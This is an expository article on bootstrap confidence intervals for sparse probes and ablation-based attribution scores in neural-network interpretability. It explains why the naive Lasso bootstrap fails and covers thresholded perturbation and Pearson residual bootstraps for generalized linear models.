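# Bootstrap confidence intervals for sparse probes and attribution scores in neural networks

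## What the coefficients and intervals refer to

A bootstrap confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown quantity, computed by fitting the same model to many resampled versions of the data and recording how much the estimate varies. In a regression, the unknown quantity is usually a coefficient, which measures how the predicted response changes when one feature changes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, also use regressions. A researcher fits a small regression to a large network, finds that most of the coefficients are exactly zero, and interprets the rest as facts about the network, such as which features matter or which sentence produced the answer.

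Such readings are estimated from finite data and would differ somewhat on other data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings are statistical estimates and need a measure of uncertainty. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper recommends bootstrap variability as one such measure, partly because refitting can reuse stored data from the network and so takes little compute. But the meaning of an interval depends on which quantity it is supposed to contain. For neural networks there are at least three candidates, and "model parameter" can mean any of them.

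### Probes, attribution scores and sparse autoencoders

A language model receives a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through many layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The weights are the numbers by which the layers multiply the activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each text.

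A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, that a researcher fits to activations to predict a property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher collects activation vectors $h$ from one layer, labels each with the property, such as part of speech or sentiment, and fits $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's parameters and $g$ converts its raw output into a prediction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that the first such studies date from 2015 and used word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) extended the idea to the layers of deep networks. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not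 use it.

An attribution score measures how much a part of the input contributed to an output. Some methods get such scores from gradients. Others delete parts of the input and see what happens to the output, and these are the ones that lead to a regression. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, work with a language model that has answered a question from a supplied document. Their procedure goes as follows:

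1. Draw random ablation masks, which are strings of zeros and ones with one digit per sentence of the document.
2. For each mask, delete the sentences marked zero and compute the probability that the model would still give its original answer.
3. Fit a sparse linear regression that predicts this probability, on a transformed scale, from the mask.

Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution score. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the researchers used only 32 masks for a document of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

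A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features, called latents. An encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$ of latent values, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

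which is the reconstruction error plus a charge on the size of the latent values. As a result only a very small fraction of latents is nonzero for a given token, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. How well the method works is still hard to say: Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, went through 138 studies and report that differences in design and evaluation complicate any overall verdict. SAEs matter here because a researcher can fit a probe to the latents in place of the raw activations. Each coefficient then belongs to a latent that a person may be able to interpret.

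### The regression and its penalty

Suppose the data have $n$ rows, each for one observation (a text, a token or an ablation mask). Row $i$ has a list of feature values $x_i$ and a response $y_i$. The table of all the feature values is called the design. Statisticians call the design fixed if they treat it as given, and random if a repeated study would produce a different one.

A generalized linear model (GLM) is a regression in which some function of the mean response is linear in the features:

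$$g(\mu_i) = x_i^\top \beta, \qquad \mu_i = \mathbb{E}(y_i).$$

The function $g$ is the link function and $\beta$ is the list of coefficients. Ordinary linear regression uses the identity link, so the mean is linear in the features. In logistic regression the response is zero or one, the mean $\mu_i$ is the probability of a one, and the link is the logit, $\log\{\mu_i/(1-\mu_i)\}$. A coefficient of 0.7 therefore means that one extra unit of the feature multiplies the odds by $e^{0.7}$, or about two.

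The Lasso adds a penalty to the fit. In the notation of Choudhury and Das (2024), in *Bootstrapping Lasso in Generalized Linear Models*, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \Big\{ -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\beta) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\beta_j| \Big\},$$

where $\ell_i(\beta)$ is the log-likelihood of row $i$ (a measure of how well the coefficients predict that row's response), $p$ is the number of features, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets how strongly the Lasso shrinks the coefficients. For logistic regression the first sum is

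$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ \log\big(1 + e^{x_i^\top\beta}\big) - y_i\, x_i^\top \beta \Big\}.$$

The absolute value in the penalty produces exact zeros because it has a kink at zero. A coefficient moves away from zero only if doing so improves the log-likelihood at a rate greater than $\lambda$ per unit of the coefficient. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients, leaving them somewhat too close to zero.

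The meaning of a coefficient depends on the scale of the features and the scale of the penalty. The penalty per unit is the same for every coefficient, so an activation with large values is penalised less, because it needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect on the prediction. Analysts therefore usually standardise the features first, as *Stable variable ranking and selection in regularized logistic regression* recommends, and a coefficient then refers to a change of one standard deviation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which follows the ContextCite recipe, sets the penalty to 0.01 in the software library scikit-learn. That library averages the squared error over rows, whereas the formula above sums it, so with 32 rows a setting of 0.01 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.32$. Penalties from different papers can be compared only after checking whether each paper averages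 or sums the squared error.

ContextCite fits a linear regression, not a logistic one, although it uses a logit. The response is already a probability, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the logit to it because a linear prediction of the probability itself could fall outside the range from zero to one. They then minimise squared error, so the model has an identity link and a transformed response. In a probe for a yes-or-no property, the responses are zeros and ones, and the logit is the link.

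The L1 penalty in the SAE formula applies to the latent values for each token, so different tokens can activate different latents. The Lasso penalty instead applies to the probe's coefficients, and a feature with a zero coefficient does not contribute to the prediction for any row.

### Coverage and the bootstrap

The target coefficient is the quantity that an interval should contain. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to produce intervals that contain the target in 90% of repeated studies. The procedure's coverage is the share of intervals that actually do. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage is a property of a long series of intervals from valid applications, not the probability that one particular interval, such as 0.40 to 0.90, contains the target. This misreading is common.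 *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how people read statistical results, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval provides.

In that definition, Greenland and colleagues use "valid" to cover every assumption about how the data arose and how the analyst chose which results to present. If an analyst looks at fifty coefficients and reports intervals only for the three largest, the assumptions no longer hold, even if each interval would have been valid on its own.

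The bootstrap imitates repeating a study many times to see how much an estimate varies. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, describes it as treating the data as if they were the population. Here $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimate of one coefficient, $\beta_j$ is its target, and $\hat\beta_j^*$ is the estimate from a resampled dataset. The analyst wants to know how $\hat\beta_j - \beta_j$ varies from study to study, but $\beta_j$ is unknown. So the analyst resamples and refits perhaps a thousand times, and looks at how $\hat\beta_j^* - \hat\beta_j$ varies instead. For example, the estimate might be 0.70, with the middle 90% of these differences running from −0.20 to 0.30. If the real errors behave the same way, the 90% interval for the target runs from 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 to 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90.

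There are several ways to produce the resampled data:

- In the pairs bootstrap, the analyst draws $n$ rows with replacement, keeping each row's features and response together, and refits.
- In the residual bootstrap, the analyst holds the design fixed, adds randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values to make new responses, and refits.
- In the perturbation bootstrap, the analyst keeps every row but gives each one a random positive weight in the log-likelihood before refitting.

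El Karoui and Purdom (2016) point out in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* that the residual bootstrap assumes a fixed design and a correct model for the mean response, while the pairs bootstrap assumes neither. All of these methods also need the refitted estimates to vary around the original estimate as that estimate varies around its target. For the Lasso, the ordinary bootstrap does not meet this condition when some target coefficients are zero.

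### Three meanings of "model parameter"

Coverage describes how often intervals from repeated studies would contain the parameter, so it has meaning only once we specify what each repetition involves. For neural networks, that depends on which "parameter" the interval is for.

| "Parameter" | Row | Response | What would vary in a repeated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight inside the network | A training example, such as a token with the text before it | The correct output, such as the next token | The training data, the random starting weights and the order of the examples |
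| A coefficient of a probe | A text or token, with its activations as features | A label for some property of the text or token | The sample of texts and their labels, with the network unchanged |
| A coefficient of a simple model fitted to outputs under ablation | An ablation mask | The logit of the probability of the original answer | The random masks, with the network, document and answer unchanged |

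This kind of interval is least suited to the network's own weights, which are what engineers normally mean by parameters. A network with many layers is not a GLM, so theorems about GLM coefficients do not apply to its weights. Repeating the study would mean training the network again, and different sets of weights can compute the same function, so it is unclear what value a single weight should be compared with.

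In probing, the network stays fixed while the researcher draws new texts and records their activations, so the design is random. The researcher also has to choose what counts as a row. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages its token scores over each text, so it gives one output per text. Another researcher might treat each token as a row, get hundreds of rows from the same document, and report a much larger sample size. If the features are SAE latents, the researcher also has to choose whether to treat the SAE as fixed or as retrained for each new sample of texts.

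The ablation case is unusual because the network returns the same probability every time for a given mask and answer, so the response has no noise in the ordinary sense. The population of masks is also finite, since 98 sentences allow $2^{98}$ masks, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. With unlimited computing power, a researcher could run them all and compute the target coefficients exactly. An interval based on 32 masks therefore describes only the uncertainty from running 32 masks instead of all of them. It doesn't measure how the scores would change with another document or a reworded question. A researcher who wants to generalise that far needs data with documents or questions as rows.

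If the GLM were true, the intervals' target would be the true $\beta$. Choudhury and Das aim to cover this unpenalised $\beta$, so they count the shrinkage from the penalty as an error in the estimate. But few people believe that a property of a text follows a logistic regression on activations exactly, or that the effects of deleting sentences simply add up. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) proposes keeping the model and changing the target to the best-approximation coefficient, which is the coefficient of the regression of that form that best fits the whole population. This coefficient exists whether or not the model is true.

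The drawback is that the target now depends on which feature values occur. For example, if the response is exactly $x^2$, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 2 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The targets differ even though the model and the relationship between $x$ and the response are the same. For this reason, *Models as Approximations II* (2016) concludes that analysts should treat random features as random, and *Assumption Lean Regression* favors the pairs bootstrap over the residual bootstrap. In interpretability, the target therefore depends partly on the researcher's own choices. ContextCite draws masks uniformly, so a typical mask deletes about half the document. Someone who deleted one sentence in ten could get different target coefficients from the same network, document and answer, and both sets would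 be correct.

A 90% interval should contain its target in 90% of repeated studies, which requires the target to be defined. A network weight has no clear target. Probe and ablation coefficients have definable targets, and the coverage of their intervals depends on whether the rows are independent, whether the link function is correct, whether the design is fixed or random, and the number of features per row.

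## Why the ordinary bootstrap fails for the Lasso

The ordinary bootstrap fails when some true coefficients are exactly zero, which is when people usually choose the Lasso. Because the Lasso penalty has a kink at zero, an estimate behaves differently when the true coefficient is zero than when it isn't. The bootstrap uses the estimate in place of the true coefficient, and the estimate is often slightly above or below zero when the true coefficient is zero.

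### How the Lasso's errors are distributed

In most regressions the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many rows halve it. Multiplying the error by $\sqrt n$ gives a quantity whose size stays about the same as the data grow. For the Lasso this quantity is $u = \sqrt n(\hat\beta - \beta)$. Since $\hat\beta$ minimises the penalised criterion, $u$ minimises the change in that criterion when the coefficients move from $\beta$ to $\beta + u/\sqrt n$:

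$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \Big\{\ell_i\big(\beta + u/\sqrt n\big) - \ell_i(\beta)\Big\} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^p \Big( \big|\beta_j + u_j/\sqrt n\big| - |\beta_j| \Big).$$

With many rows, the log-likelihood part is close to a quadratic, $\tfrac12 u^\top L u - u^\top Z$. The matrix $L$ is the average information per row about the coefficients. In linear regression with a noise variance of one, $L$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$; logistic regression weights each term in that average by $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$. The vector $Z$ comes from the noise in the responses and is normal with mean zero and covariance $L$. Without a penalty, the minimiser would be $L^{-1}Z$, the usual normally distributed error.

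The penalty part depends on the true coefficient. If $\beta_j$ is not zero, a shift of $u_j/\sqrt n$ eventually becomes too small to change its sign, so the penalty changes by $\lambda u_j\,\mathrm{sgn}(\beta_j)/\sqrt n$, where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive coefficient and −1 for a negative one. If $\beta_j$ is zero, a shift in either direction raises the penalty, by $\lambda |u_j|/\sqrt n$. Now suppose that $\lambda$ grows with the number of rows so that $\lambda/\sqrt n$ approaches a constant $\lambda_0$. The distribution of the scaled error then approaches that of the minimiser of

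$$V(u) = \tfrac12 u^\top L u - u^\top Z + \lambda_0 \Big\{ \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0} u_j\, \mathrm{sgn}(\beta_j) + \sum_{j:\,\beta_j = 0} |u_j| \Big\}.$$

Knight and Fu proved this for linear regression in *Asymptotics for Lasso-type Estimators* (2000), and Choudhury and Das extended it to generalized linear models. Both results assume independent rows, a correct model, and a fixed number of features as the number of rows grows.

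An analyst cannot compute intervals directly from $V$, because the formula requires knowing which coefficients are zero and the signs of the others. Standard-error formulas also had problems. For example, Knight and Fu note that the approximation in the original 1996 Lasso paper gives a standard error of zero whenever the estimate is zero. The bootstrap seemed to avoid both problems.

### One coefficient with a true value of zero

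The simplest case has one feature, with $L = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\lambda_0 = 1$. One unit of $u$ is then one standard error of the unpenalised estimate, and $Z$ is that estimate, measured in standard errors. The function to minimise is

$$V(u) = \tfrac12 u^2 - uZ + |u|.$$

$V$ initially changes at the rate $1 - Z$ as we move right from zero, and at the rate $1 + Z$ as we move left. If $Z$ lies between −1 and 1, both rates are positive, so $V$ rises in both directions and its minimum is at exactly zero. Otherwise, the minimum is at $Z$ moved one unit towards zero. For example, $Z = 0.4$ gives an estimate of 0, and $Z = 2$ gives 1.

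When a feature's true coefficient is zero, the Lasso's error is exactly zero for any standard normal noise value $Z$ between −1 and 1, which occurs with probability 0.683. The remaining 0.317 is spread continuously over positive and negative errors. When the true coefficient is positive, the penalty term is a straight line, so the error is $Z - 1$, which has a continuous normal distribution centred one standard error below zero.

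When features are correlated, the probability that an estimate is exactly zero also depends on the other features. Knight and Fu give the example of a regression on $x$ and $x^2$ in which only $x$ has an effect. With $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two features have a correlation of 0.97. Knight and Fu do not halve the squared error, so their penalty constant of 2 corresponds to $\lambda_0 = 1$ here. At that penalty, the estimate for $x^2$ is exactly zero with probability 0.55. When it isn't zero, it is almost always positive, because the penalty shrinks the coefficient of $x$ and a positive coefficient on $x^2$ makes up for part of the reduction.

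### What the naive bootstrap computes

In the naive bootstrap, the analyst treats the Lasso estimate as the truth and records how far each refitted estimate lies from $\hat\beta$. To find the distribution of these differences, the same derivation applies with $\hat\beta$ in place of $\beta$. Let $t_j = \sqrt n\,\hat\beta_j$ be the scaled estimate for an irrelevant feature. Its penalty term is no longer $\lambda_0|u_j|$ but

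$$\lambda_0 \big( |t_j + u_j| - |t_j| \big).$$

The kink has moved from $u_j = 0$ to $u_j = -t_j$. If the Lasso estimate is exactly zero, then $t_j = 0$ and the two terms are equal. If the estimate is nonzero, the lump of probability moves too, because a refitted estimate of exactly zero now counts as an error of $-t_j$.

In the one-coefficient example, a refitted estimate is a normal draw centred on $t$, shrunk towards zero by 1. If $Z = 2$, the Lasso estimate is 1, and the refitted estimate is zero whenever the new noise lies between −2 and 0, which happens with probability 0.477. The table compares the resulting bootstrap distribution with the true one.

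| Error, in standard errors | True probability | Naive bootstrap when $Z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Exactly −1 | 0 | 0.477 |
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.136 | 0.341 |
| Exactly 0 | 0.683 | 0 |
| Above 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |

The true errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.39. The bootstrap errors average −0.61 and have a standard deviation of 0.59, so an analyst would report a bias that does not exist and a standard error about 50% too large. If $Z$ had fallen between −1 and 1, the estimate would have been zero and the naive bootstrap would have given the right distribution. But the analyst sees only the estimate. An estimate of 1 could come from a true value of 0, 1 or 2, and the correct error distribution depends on which it is.

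The effect on an interval is smaller here than the table might suggest. The construction from the previous section subtracts the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors from the estimate. At $Z = 2$, the correct 90% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.65, and the naive one runs from 0.36 to 2.00. Each interval excludes zero only when $Z$ is beyond ±1.645, so the naive interval still covers a true value of exactly zero in 90% of studies. This coverage depends on the tails of the two distributions agreeing in the one-feature case, and they do not agree for nonzero true values near zero.

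A misplaced kink is more likely with several features. If ten irrelevant features are uncorrelated and each estimate is zero with probability 0.683, all ten are zero in only about 2% of studies, and at least one kink is misplaced in the other 98%. The matrix $L$ also links the coefficients of correlated features, so a misplaced kink for an irrelevant feature can distort the bootstrap errors of a relevant one.

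### Why more data does not help

More rows do not fix the problem, because everything in the example is measured in standard errors. With 100 rows and a standard error of 0.1, a draw of $Z = 2$ gives an estimate of 0.1, and the bootstrap puts probability 0.477 on an error of exactly −0.1. With a million rows, the standard error is 0.001, and the same probability falls on an error of −0.001. The estimate and the bootstrap noise shrink at the same rate, so the estimate stays the same number of standard errors from the kink at zero. More refits do not help either, because they only approximate the wrong distribution more precisely.

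The bootstrap distribution converges to a random distribution that depends on $t$ even in the limit. Two researchers who each collect a million rows from the same population can get visibly different bootstrap distributions, while the true distribution of the error is the same for both. Knight and Fu gave a heuristic derivation of this limit in 2000. Chatterjee and Lahiri proved it for the residual bootstrap in linear regression in *Asymptotic properties of the residual bootstrap for lasso estimators* (2010). Choudhury and Das proved the corresponding result for the perturbation bootstrap in GLMs.

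Knight and Fu's derivation also helps to isolate the cause of the failure, which requires both a penalty with a kink at zero and a true coefficient of zero. If every true coefficient is nonzero, the limit of the bootstrap distribution is not random and the bootstrap works. It also works with zero coefficients if the penalty is on squared coefficients, as in ridge regression, because a squared penalty has no kink.

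The pairs bootstrap, which the previous section recommended for random designs, is also invalid for the Lasso in its naive form, as Camponovo (2015) shows in *On the validity of the pairs bootstrap for lasso estimators*. Drawing rows with replacement gives each row a whole-number weight, so the pairs bootstrap reweights the log-likelihood just as the perturbation bootstrap does. This creates an additional difficulty, because in both cases the reweighted log-likelihood peaks near the unpenalised estimate rather than the Lasso estimate. Das and Lahiri (2017), in *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap*, identify this as a fault of the plain perturbation method, and Choudhury and Das add a linear term to the criterion to remove it.

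Without that correction, the one-coefficient bootstrap can be wrong even when the Lasso estimate is zero. If $Z = 0.8$, the estimate is 0, but the plain refits scatter around 0.8 before shrinkage, so they are exactly zero with probability 0.543 instead of 0.683. The naive perturbation bootstrap in Choudhury and Das's theorem includes the correction and still fails, because the correction cannot move the kink.

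Refitting causes a further problem for intervals taken directly from the percentiles of the refitted estimates. In the one-feature example with a large positive coefficient, the Lasso estimate averages one standard error below the truth. Each refit shrinks the estimate again, so the refitted estimates average two standard errors below the truth. The earlier construction accounts for the second shrinkage by taking differences from the original estimate, but taking percentiles directly does not. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, call this kind of effect "extra bias". They asked whether bootstrap intervals might still have the right coverage on average over all the coefficients, even if coverage was too high for some and too low for others. In simulations of ridge regression with 200 rows and 20, 100 or 200 features, average coverage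 fell further below the intended level as the number of features rose. They report that the Lasso does even worse.

### Why one penalty cannot do both jobs

The naive bootstrap would be right if the Lasso set every irrelevant coefficient to exactly zero with probability approaching one, because then $t_j$ would be zero and the kink would be in the right place. A larger penalty makes this more likely. In the one-coefficient example, the estimate is wrongly nonzero when $|Z| > \lambda_0$, which has probability 0.317 for $\lambda_0 = 1$, 0.046 for $\lambda_0 = 2$ and 0.003 for $\lambda_0 = 3$. This probability goes to zero only if $\lambda_0$ grows without limit.

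But the penalty also shrinks each relevant coefficient by $\lambda_0$ standard errors. If $\lambda_0$ grows without limit, so does the bias, measured in standard errors. Suppose $\lambda = n^{3/4}$ and the standard error is $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 100 rows to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 0.1 to 0.01, but it cuts the bias only from 0.32 to 0.10, which is ten standard errors. The estimate still converges to the truth, but it loses root-n accuracy, meaning its error no longer shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

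Lahiri (2021), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for variable selection consistency of the LASSO*, proves under fairly general conditions that if the penalty is large enough for the Lasso to select exactly the right features, its estimates of the nonzero coefficients cannot have root-n accuracy, even individually. The result also covers settings where the number of features grows with the number of rows.

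Bach (2008), in *Bolasso*, works out what happens in linear regression for every rate at which the penalty might grow, with the number of features fixed:

| Growth of $\lambda$ | Irrelevant features | Relevant coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than $n$ | All estimates are zero | All estimates are zero |
| In proportion to $n$ | Zero or not, depending on the correlations | Estimates settle on wrong values |
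| Between $\sqrt n$ and $n$ | All zero, if the correlations allow it | Correct in the limit, but without root-n accuracy |
| In proportion to $\sqrt n$ | Any combination can be nonzero | Root-n accuracy, with some shrinkage |
| Slower than $\sqrt n$ | All nonzero | Root-n accuracy, with no lasting shrinkage |

The formula for $V$ covers the last two rows. The naive bootstrap fails in the second-to-last row, where the Lasso keeps every relevant feature with probability approaching one, but the probability that each irrelevant feature gets a nonzero estimate does not approach zero. In the last row, $\lambda_0$ is zero, so $V$ has no kink to obstruct the bootstrap, but the Lasso no longer removes any features.

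Bach's simulations show the same pattern at a realistic sample size. He generated 256 datasets of 1,000 rows with 16 features, eight of them relevant. For one set of correlated features, no penalty made the Lasso select exactly the right eight. Over a range of penalties, however, the Lasso always kept the relevant eight and kept the others only some of the time. Bach's method, the Bolasso, therefore keeps only the features that the Lasso selects in every bootstrap refit, since an irrelevant feature usually drops out of at least one. So refitting can help find the right features even where it gives the wrong distribution for their coefficients.

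Software settings determine the penalty's growth rate. Leaving scikit-learn's penalty at 0.01 while adding data corresponds to $\lambda = 0.01n$, which is the second row of the table. The estimates then settle on values that are too small, however much data there is. Most analysts instead choose the penalty by K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into K groups and picks the penalty that best predicts each group from the others. Choudhury and Das (2025) prove in *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the Validity of Bootstrap* that, for linear regression with a fixed number of features, this penalty grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. The resulting estimates have root-n accuracy but do not reliably select the right features, and this is the case in which the naive bootstrap fails.

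The conflict arises with a single penalty, so it might be avoided by fitting with one estimate and centring the bootstrap on another, such as the thresholded Lasso. Knight and Fu suggested centring on an estimate that is almost always zero when the true coefficient is zero, but they warned that this might cause more problems in practice than it solved.

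## Two bootstraps that work for Lasso-penalised generalized linear models

The naive bootstrap fails because the Lasso often gives an irrelevant feature a small nonzero estimate, and the refits are then centred on that estimate as if it were a real effect. Chatterjee and Lahiri (2011), in *Bootstrapping Lasso Estimators*, fixed this for linear regression by centring the refits on a second estimate, which replaces small coefficients with zeros. Choudhury and Das extended the fix to GLMs and gave two ways to produce the refits, one that puts random weights on the rows and another that resamples residuals.

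### Centring on the thresholded Lasso

The thresholded Lasso keeps each Lasso coefficient that is larger in size than a cutoff $a_n$ and sets the others to zero:

$$\tilde\beta_j = \begin{cases} \hat\beta_j & \text{if } |\hat\beta_j| > a_n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cutoff has to shrink as rows are added, but not too fast:

$$a_n \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log n}{\sqrt n\; a_n} \to 0 .$$

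With enough rows, the Lasso's errors are smaller than $(\log n)/\sqrt n$. The second condition makes the cutoff much larger than this bound, so the cutoff removes every irrelevant feature. The first condition eventually brings the cutoff below every nonzero true coefficient, so the relevant features stay. Any cutoff $n^{-c}$ with $c$ strictly between 0 and ½ satisfies both. Choudhury and Das mostly use $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.27 for 50 rows and 0.13 for 500.

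In the one-coefficient example from the previous section, with 100 rows and a standard error of 0.1, a noise value of $Z = 2$ gave an irrelevant feature an estimate of 0.1. The cutoff $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.215, so the thresholded estimate is zero and the refits have their kink in the right place. The upper end of the 90% interval is then the correct 1.65 standard errors instead of the naive 2.00. An irrelevant feature's estimate passes this cutoff only if $Z$ is beyond ±3.15, which has a probability of about 0.002. With 10,000 rows, $Z$ would have to be beyond ±5.6.

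The analyst still builds the reported interval around the ordinary Lasso estimate, and uses the thresholded estimate in place of the true coefficients only during the refits. Because the cutoff selects the features, the penalty can stay light enough for root-n accuracy. The method therefore avoids the conflict between selecting the right features and estimating their coefficients accurately.

The rate condition does not determine which cutoff to use for a particular dataset. For $a_n = n^{-1/3}$, the ratio that should go to zero is about 2.1 at 100 rows and stays above 1 until there are about 24 million rows. At realistic sample sizes, the evidence for using a cutoff therefore comes from examples and simulations. A cutoff can also remove a real effect. With 100 rows, the estimate of a true coefficient of 0.15 would usually fall below the cutoff of 0.215, and such weak coefficients are the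 main difficulty for the method.

### The perturbation bootstrap

Choudhury and Das's first algorithm works as follows for linear and logistic regression with their usual links:

1. Fit the Lasso with penalty $\lambda$ to get $\hat\beta$, and apply the cutoff to get $\tilde\beta$.
2. Compute the fitted mean $\tilde\mu_i$ of each row from $\tilde\beta$.
3. Draw an independent random weight $G_i \ge 0$ for each row, from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.
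4. Find the coefficients $\hat\beta^*$ that minimise
$$-\sum_{i=1}^n G_i\,\ell_i(\beta) \;+\; \beta^\top \sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \tilde\mu_i)\,x_i \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j=1}^p|\beta_j| .$$
5. Record $\hat\beta^* - \tilde\beta$, and repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.
6. For a 90% interval for $\beta_j$, subtract the 95th and 5th percentiles of the recorded differences from $\hat\beta_j$.

For other links, each term in the second sum has an extra factor that depends on the link. The simulations use exponential weights. The method also allows Poisson weights, which make it resemble the pairs bootstrap.

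The second term in step 4 is the linear correction. At the true coefficients, the slope of the log-likelihood is pure noise with an average of zero, and the refits need to reproduce this at $\tilde\beta$. With weights alone, the slope of the first term at $\tilde\beta$ averages $-\sum_i (y_i-\tilde\mu_i)x_i$ over the random weights. This is generally not zero, because $\tilde\beta$ is not the unpenalised estimate. Adding the correction leaves a slope of

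$$-\sum_{i=1}^n (G_i - 1)(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)\,x_i ,$$

which does average zero. In the one-coefficient example with $Z = 0.8$, the correction raises the probability of an exact zero from 0.543 to the correct 0.683.

The correction matters less for the adaptive Lasso, which penalises a coefficient more heavily if its initial estimate was small. According to *Perturbation Bootstrap in Adaptive Lasso* (2017), random weights alone give the right distribution for this estimator in the limit, and centring the criterion properly makes the approximation more accurate.

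In linear regression, Das and Lahiri show that each refit is an ordinary Lasso on the original features with new responses

$$z_i = x_i^\top\tilde\beta + (G_i-1)\,(y_i - x_i^\top\tilde\beta),$$

so any standard Lasso software can do it. In logistic regression the refit is no longer a standard Lasso problem, and Choudhury and Das solved it with a general-purpose convex optimiser.

### The Pearson residual bootstrap

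The ordinary residual bootstrap moves residuals from one row to another, which makes sense only if they all have the same variance. In logistic regression, a residual's variance depends on the fitted probability: it is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. Dividing each residual by its model-based standard deviation gives Pearson residuals, which all have a variance of one if the model is correct. At a fitted probability of 0.5, the Pearson residual is 1 or −1, and at 0.9 it is 0.33 for a label of one and −3 for a label of zero.

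For logistic regression, the second algorithm is:

1. Fit the Lasso, apply the cutoff and compute the fitted probabilities $\tilde\mu_i$, as before.
2. Compute the Pearson residuals $e_i = (y_i-\tilde\mu_i)/\sqrt{\tilde\mu_i(1-\tilde\mu_i)}$ and subtract their average.
3. Multiply each row of features by $\sqrt{\tilde\mu_i(1-\tilde\mu_i)}$, and call the resulting table $\tilde G$.
4. Draw $n$ residuals $e^*$ with replacement and form new responses $\tilde G\tilde\beta + e^*$.
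5. Find the coefficients $\hat\beta^*$ that minimise
$$\tfrac12\big\|(\tilde G\tilde\beta + e^*) - \tilde G\beta\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^p|\beta_j| .$$
6. Record $\hat\beta^*-\tilde\beta$, repeat from step 4, and form intervals as in the perturbation bootstrap.

Step 5 fits a least-squares Lasso even though the original model was logistic and the new responses are not zeros and ones. This works because, with many rows, the Lasso's error depends on the log-likelihood only through its quadratic approximation, which the least-squares problem reproduces. Each refit can therefore use fast existing Lasso algorithms, which is the method's main advantage.

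### What the theorems assume

Choudhury and Das prove that both bootstrap distributions converge to the true distribution of the Lasso's error. Their basic setting has a fixed design, independent responses, a fixed number of features, and a mean response that follows the link function exactly. They add six numbered conditions:

- C.1: The model is a linear regression, or its responses are nonnegative and its log-likelihood has a shape that gives the penalised criterion a single minimum. Logistic, Poisson and gamma regression with their usual links qualify.
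- C.2: The average information per row approaches an invertible matrix, so no feature is a linear combination of the others, even in the limit.
- C.3: The link function is smooth.
- C.4: The feature values stay within a fixed bound.
- C.5: The average sixth power of the responses stays bounded, which is automatic for zeros and ones.
- C.6: $\lambda/\sqrt n$ approaches a finite constant, which may be zero.

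Most of these conditions are mild. For linear and logistic regression, Choudhury and Das drop C.3 and replace the bound in C.4 with limits on averages, so occasional very large feature values are allowed. C.6 is easier to break by accident, because a constant penalty setting in scikit-learn violates it.

The basic setting assumes independent rows and a fixed number of features, and these assumptions are more demanding than the numbered conditions. Under independence, many related rows cannot be counted as separate observations. The theorems describe what happens as the number of rows grows while the features stay the same, so they do not cover a probe with thousands of activations and a few hundred texts. *Monte Carlo Simulation for Lasso-Type Problems by Estimator Augmentation* (2014) points out the same limit in Chatterjee and Lahiri's original result, and derives bounds for a related method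 that can handle more features than rows.

When the design is random, as it is when a researcher samples new texts for a probe, the perturbation bootstrap remains valid under four further conditions:

- D.1: The rows, with features and response taken together, are independent draws from one population.
- D.2: Given its features, each row's response has exactly the mean that the model specifies.
- D.3: The average of $(y_i-\mu_i)^2 x_i x_i^\top$ (with an extra factor for some links) approaches an invertible matrix.
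- D.4: The features are bounded, though limits on their moments can replace this.

D.3 and D.4 serve the same purpose as C.2 and C.4. D.2 is the strongest condition because it requires the model to be true, not just the best approximation of its kind. A wrong conditional mean is a central problem for attribution scores.

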